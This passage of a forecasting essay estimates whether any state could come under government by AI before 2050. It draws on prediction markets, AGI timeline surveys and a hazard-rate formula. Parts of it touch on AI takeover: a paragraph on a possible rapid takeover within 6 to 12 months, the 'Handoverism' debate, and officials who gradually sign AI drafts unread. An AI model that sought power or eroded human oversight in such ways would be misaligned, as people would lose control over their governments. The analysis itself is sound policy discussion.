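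More capable AI also doesn't create a right answer where people have never agreed on one. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade the models against, and the Emirati target of doubling the accuracy of complex decisions has the same problem. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) offers a partial solution by translating decisions into formal logic that a program can check. In its example, a Californian lost food benefits because his income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The rule already fixes the outcome in that case, so the method helps least with the discretionary decisions that matter most for government by AI.

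For those decisions, optimists would use the same checks as for judges, such as written reasons and appeals. They would also add checks that judges would never tolerate, such as having the model decide one case five times with the facts in a different order. These extra checks can expose an unreliable model, but would miss one that gives the same bad answer each time. Posner would leave the closest cases to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

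A better model wouldn't settle how to rank conflicting aims either, such as limiting the cost of lorry brakes and saving lives. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its system for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would give them, and people objected that this could be unfair to the elderly. After 20 years, public consultation produced a formula with ten variables.

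AI mediation could plausibly help people rank their aims in months instead of decades, while leaving the ranking to them. But the mediator's designers would first have to choose how to combine people's opinions. An early version of the Habermas Machine could weigh everyone's preferences equally or consider only those of the most dissatisfied person, and these methods can produce different winners.

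Finally, most states would have to get their models from abroad, and a supplier's government could order it to cut them off. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access to its models from China, where it had never officially offered them, and developers there had to switch to other suppliers within weeks. A ministry would need much longer to switch. The supplier could also quietly change how the model treats certain cases, which would be harder to notice than an outage.

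Optimists recommend open-weight models, which a state can download and run on its own computers. No one can withdraw a copy that the state already has, and the state can test every change before adopting it. Such models have usually been somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. That may be acceptable for permits and pensions, though perhaps less so for defence against a rival with a better model. The state would also need its own engineers to find and repair hidden faults and to retrain the model as laws change.

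## How far it could go before 2050

Better models and more careful testing could reduce many of these obstacles before 2050. Government by AI would still require a state or region to give its decisions to AI or lose control of them to it, and few people have tried to forecast whether this will happen. Most published forecasts are about AI systems that win or hold political office.

### Bets on AI officeholders

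Michihito Matsuda, who ran for mayor of Tama in 2018 with AI as his adviser, has predicted that AI will replace all politicians by 2050. Forecasters on public sites don't expect anything like that in the United States. In Metaculus' *When will the United States have an AI president?* (2023), the median answer of 27 forecasters in October 2025 was later than 2299, the last year on the scale. They gave a 25% chance to a date before 2203. In Manifold's *Will an AI hold a high national office in the United States*, six traders in June 2025 put the chance of this happening before 2040 at 4%. The market counts presidents, vice presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, and the AI would have to make its own decisions and be legally recognised as eligible.

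Traders gave an AI a much higher chance of winning an election somewhere. Manifold's market *Will any AI or algorithm be elected as a state official* stood at 28% in April 2025, with 29 traders. It covers any constituency in any UN member state up to 2040, as long as the winner gets at least 10,000 votes. One commenter pointed out that a single win by 2040 would be enough.

But such a win could mean very little, because the campaign only has to present the AI as the real candidate and suggest that it will make the decisions. Nobody has to check afterwards whether it does. Someone who campaigned like Victor Miller in Cheyenne, won, and then ignored his chatbot might still count. The threshold rules out most small towns. According to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*, voters cast 11,036 votes in the Cheyenne primary, where Miller came fourth of six, so a winner there would have needed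 91% of them to meet the threshold.

Prediction-market prices on distant events are poor forecasts when there are few traders. In Manifold's *Will the U.S. presidency still exist until each of these years' elections?*, 21 traders put the chance that the office lasts without a break until 2052 at 69%, and until 2056 at 73%. The second figure can't be higher than the first, because an office that lasts until 2056 has also lasted until 2052.

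Mistakes like this can last for years because traders earn little by correcting them. Manifold's *Will AI become president by 2060* stood at 8% in March 2026, with five traders. Someone certain that the answer is no could bet 92 units of play money and get 100 back in 2060, a return of about 0.25% a year. The creator of Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a market on the long-term outcome of AI, admits that 2050 and 2150 are both too late for people who bet for profit. Its 73 traders put 43% on a future in which autonomous AI systems act as "benevolent gods". That is compatible with the 8%, since an AI that powerful would have little need to win an American election.

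The American presidency is also a poor guide to where AI might first govern. The Constitution requires the president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 and has lived in the country for 14 years, and changing this would take an amendment. The last regular inauguration before the 2060 deadline is in January 2057. Even if courts accepted software as a natural-born citizen, it would need to have existed by January 2022, before ChatGPT, to be old enough.

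Albania's prime minister could call Diella, an AI system, a minister without an amendment or a separate election. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* says people have promoted AI as a replacement for politicians since at least 2017. But the first government to give an AI the title of minister was Albania's, in a country of about 2.4 million people.

An AI system can also govern through a person who holds the office, such as a president who always obeys a chatbot. This wouldn't depend on when U.S. law recognizes an AI as a person, although an AI becoming president itself would. In Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?*, the median of 26 forecasters was October 2050, with a 25% chance by late 2041.

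*Will a country be run by an AI in the future?*, from the AI company Opper, comes closer to the right question, but it polled 13 language models instead of people. None chose "before 2050". One chose before 2070, eight before 2100, one a later date and three never. The models were trained on much of the same text, so their answers aren't fully independent. Each also had to pick a single period, so a model that assigned a 30% chance to "before 2050" could still have picked a later one.

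### When capable systems might arrive

A more useful estimate starts with when AI could do the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

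The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, although multiplying medians is only an approximation.

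A system that judged café permits as well as an ordinary official would be enough for a licensing office, even if it were bad at unrelated work such as designing bridges, so the office doesn't need AGI in this sense. AI capable of making most discretionary decisions could therefore arrive well before these dates.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had given two members' median dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, for AI that a company would keep even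 if it had to give up all its human software engineers.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group had said in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts therefore don't account for government intervention, which the group supports. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

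Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. This matters for government because office work is usually messier than a coding test. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

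Cautious forecasters have a poor recent record, though. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

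Other forecasts are hard to compare with these. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, but he may have an easier milestone in mind. In Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), 99 forecasters gave a 5% chance in October 2025 of reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. If the chance of no AGI by 2050 were 60%, as the institute's experts imply, a major conflict would have to occur in 11 of every 12 cases without AGI. The Metaculus forecasters therefore either think AGI by 2050 is much more likely than the institute's experts do, or think a major conflict is very likely.

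A 50% chance that AI will be able to do most of a government's rule-making by 2035 seems a fair compromise between the much lower chance implied by the institute's experts and the much higher chance implied by the AI Futures Project's dates.

### A rough formula

Someone also has to put the capable systems in charge, or fail to stop them. Suppose every state and autonomous region has the same small chance *h* of coming under government by AI in any given year. The chance that one territory avoids it for one year is 1 − *h*. The chance that *N* territories all avoid it for *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *N*·*T* times, which is very close to exp(−*N*·*T*·*h*) when *h* is small. So the chance of at least one case is

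1 − exp(−*N*·*T*·*h*).

With about 200 states and 50 autonomous regions, *N* is 250. If capable systems arrive in 2035, *T* is 15.

| Yearly chance for each territory | Average wait for a case somewhere | Chance of at least one case in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 years | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 years | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400 years | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,000 years | 0.4% |

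The answer depends almost entirely on *h*, which is an assumption, and the record so far hardly narrows it down. There has been no known case in 250 territories in the four years since ChatGPT's release, but zero cases in 1,000 territory-years would not be very surprising even if *h* were as high as 3 in 1,000. Few governments would have been tempted in those years anyway, because the AI systems weren't good enough.

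Past votes by parliaments to give up power offer a loose comparison. In 1933 the parliament of Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, voted to give up self-government, and a commission appointed by London ran the country from 1934 to 1949. In 1990 East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany. If these were the only such cases among about 150 states and regions in a century, the rate would be 1 in 7,500 per state or region per year, which gives a 26% chance of at least one case in 15 years. But both parliaments handed power to people, whom most governments would probably trust more than software. Historians might also count more cases.

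Another way to judge *h* is to think of particular places. The formula depends only on the sum of the yearly chances, so the result is also 31% if five territories each have a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and the rest have none. Each of the five would then have about a 7% chance of handing over its decisions within the 15 years. Someone who can't name five territories that likely to do so should set *h* below 1 in 10,000.

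The territories' decisions aren't independent either. They buy models from the same few companies and read the same news, so either most of them or none of them may be willing to try government by AI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *h* is zero everywhere and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one case falls from 31% to 10%. If a case did occur, several more would probably follow. Imitation after the first case doesn't change the chance of a first one.

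The formula poorly represents an AI takeover, which could bring many territories under AI rule at once. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, according to thezvi, thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who agrees would need a separate estimate for a takeover.

The other two numbers matter less. If capable systems arrived in 2030, *T* would be 20, and an *h* of 1 in 10,000 would give a 39% chance. A delay until 2040, like the one the AI Futures Project recommends for superintelligence, would reduce the chance to 22%, and governments cautious enough to agree on a delay would probably have a lower *h* too. Counting every American state, German *Land* and similar unit as an autonomous region could double *N*, but national law limits what those units may do, so their chances are probably lower than average.

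All these figures assume that capable systems exist. If the chance that they arrive by 2035 is 50%, the 31% falls to 16% and the 4% falls to 2%. Systems that arrive later would add a few percentage points at most.

### How the answer depends on the definition

Albania gave an AI system a ministerial title in 2025, so government by AI already exists if a title is enough. If AI has to make real decisions, whether it could happen before 2050 depends heavily on which decisions are required.

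| AI makes | Chance of capable systems by 2035 | Yearly chance for each territory | Chance of a case before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| most routine decisions | already capable | not needed | nearly certain |
| most discretionary individual decisions | 70% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 22% to 68% |
| also most rules and the budget | 50% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2% to 16% |

The figures in the middle two columns are judgements. The 70% reflects how much easier it is for AI to match an ordinary official than to draft a country's laws. The yearly chances are ten times higher for individual decisions than for rules because a ministry can hand permit decisions to AI without the agreement of everyone who makes the laws.

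#### Routine decisions

Some governments are already close to this, as Denmark's automated decisions show, and programs with fixed rules can do most of the work. For AI agents to make these decisions, a government would first have to replace the old programs. It may see little reason to, since applying a pension formula doesn't require a language model.

The government most likely to go first is therefore one that is rebuilding many services at once, as the United Arab Emirates is. The clearest sign that it had done so would be a published list showing, for each federal service, how many decisions an agent issues before any official sees the case. If the agents still mostly find information for staff after 2028, the estimate for the UAE should fall, but the estimate for the whole world would hardly change because more than twenty years would remain before 2050.

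#### Discretionary individual decisions

AI can take over discretionary decisions only if the law lets software exercise discretion, which German federal law generally doesn't, or if officials stop exercising it themselves. Officials could start signing whatever the software drafts without any new law, so this could happen without anyone announcing it.

Small governments would probably go first. Tuvalu has about 10,000 residents, and a few officials there do work that a large state divides among whole departments. If two of them left and an AI system took over their drafting, the others could easily end up signing files they had no time to read. Abu Dhabi is also a likely candidate because it has plenty of money, a ruler who doesn't face elections and its "AI-native" plan.

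The estimate should rise if a ministry dismisses its experienced officers soon after adopting agents, or if the UAE moves the "red line" that Omar Al Olama has drawn at decisions affecting someone's livelihood. Tests with planted errors would be even better evidence, especially if reviewers caught few of the errors.

The estimate could fall if a court quashed a large batch of permits because no official had really considered them. It could also fall if laws reserved a random share of difficult cases for people and governments kept paying for the staff. Another scandal like Robodebt might have less effect than one would expect, since governments kept automating benefits after that one.

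#### Rules and the budget

For AI to make most rules as well, ministers and legislators would have to stop changing its drafts for at least a full budget year. That period would have to begin by January 2049 to count before 2050.

Government by AI would probably happen first where only a few people make the rules. In the UAE, the Cabinet and seven rulers could come to rely on the Cabinet AI Advisor without having to persuade a parliament. A bankrupt state might give up self-government, as Newfoundland did in 1934, if its lenders trusted an AI system with the budget more than they trusted its politicians. A large democracy with two chambers and a strong constitutional court is less likely to go first, although its legislators could also gradually start approving AI-written drafts they hadn't read.

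Nesta's *Is 2026 the year machines start to take the top roles* raises the question of whether Diella is an isolated case or part of a wider trend, but ten more AI ministers with a title and no power should hardly change the estimate of how far government by AI could go before 2050. The estimate should change a lot if a party won a majority after promising to follow an AI system's advice. It should also change a lot if a cabinet's records showed that it had adopted nearly every AI-drafted bill unchanged for a year, especially if it had adopted quite different drafts just as readily in a test.

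The views of AI companies also matter. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, a public argument about "Handoverism", the idea of handing power to very capable AI, grew in November 2026. Critics accused Anthropic of planning such a handover, and its head, Dario Amodei, replied at length. The blogger thinks Anthropic has no real plan either way. If a leading developer or a government openly defended a handover, that would be a reason to raise *h*. A treaty that reserved budgets and laws for people would be a reason to lower it, at least if other states could verify compliance.

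Within the range in the table, a yearly chance of 1 in 30,000 gives about a 6% chance of at least one case before 2050. Waiting will improve this estimate only slowly. If capable systems had existed for ten years and no territory had come under government by AI, that would be strong evidence against a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which would produce no cases only 8% of the time. But it would barely help to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which would produce no cases 78% and 98% of the time, respectively.
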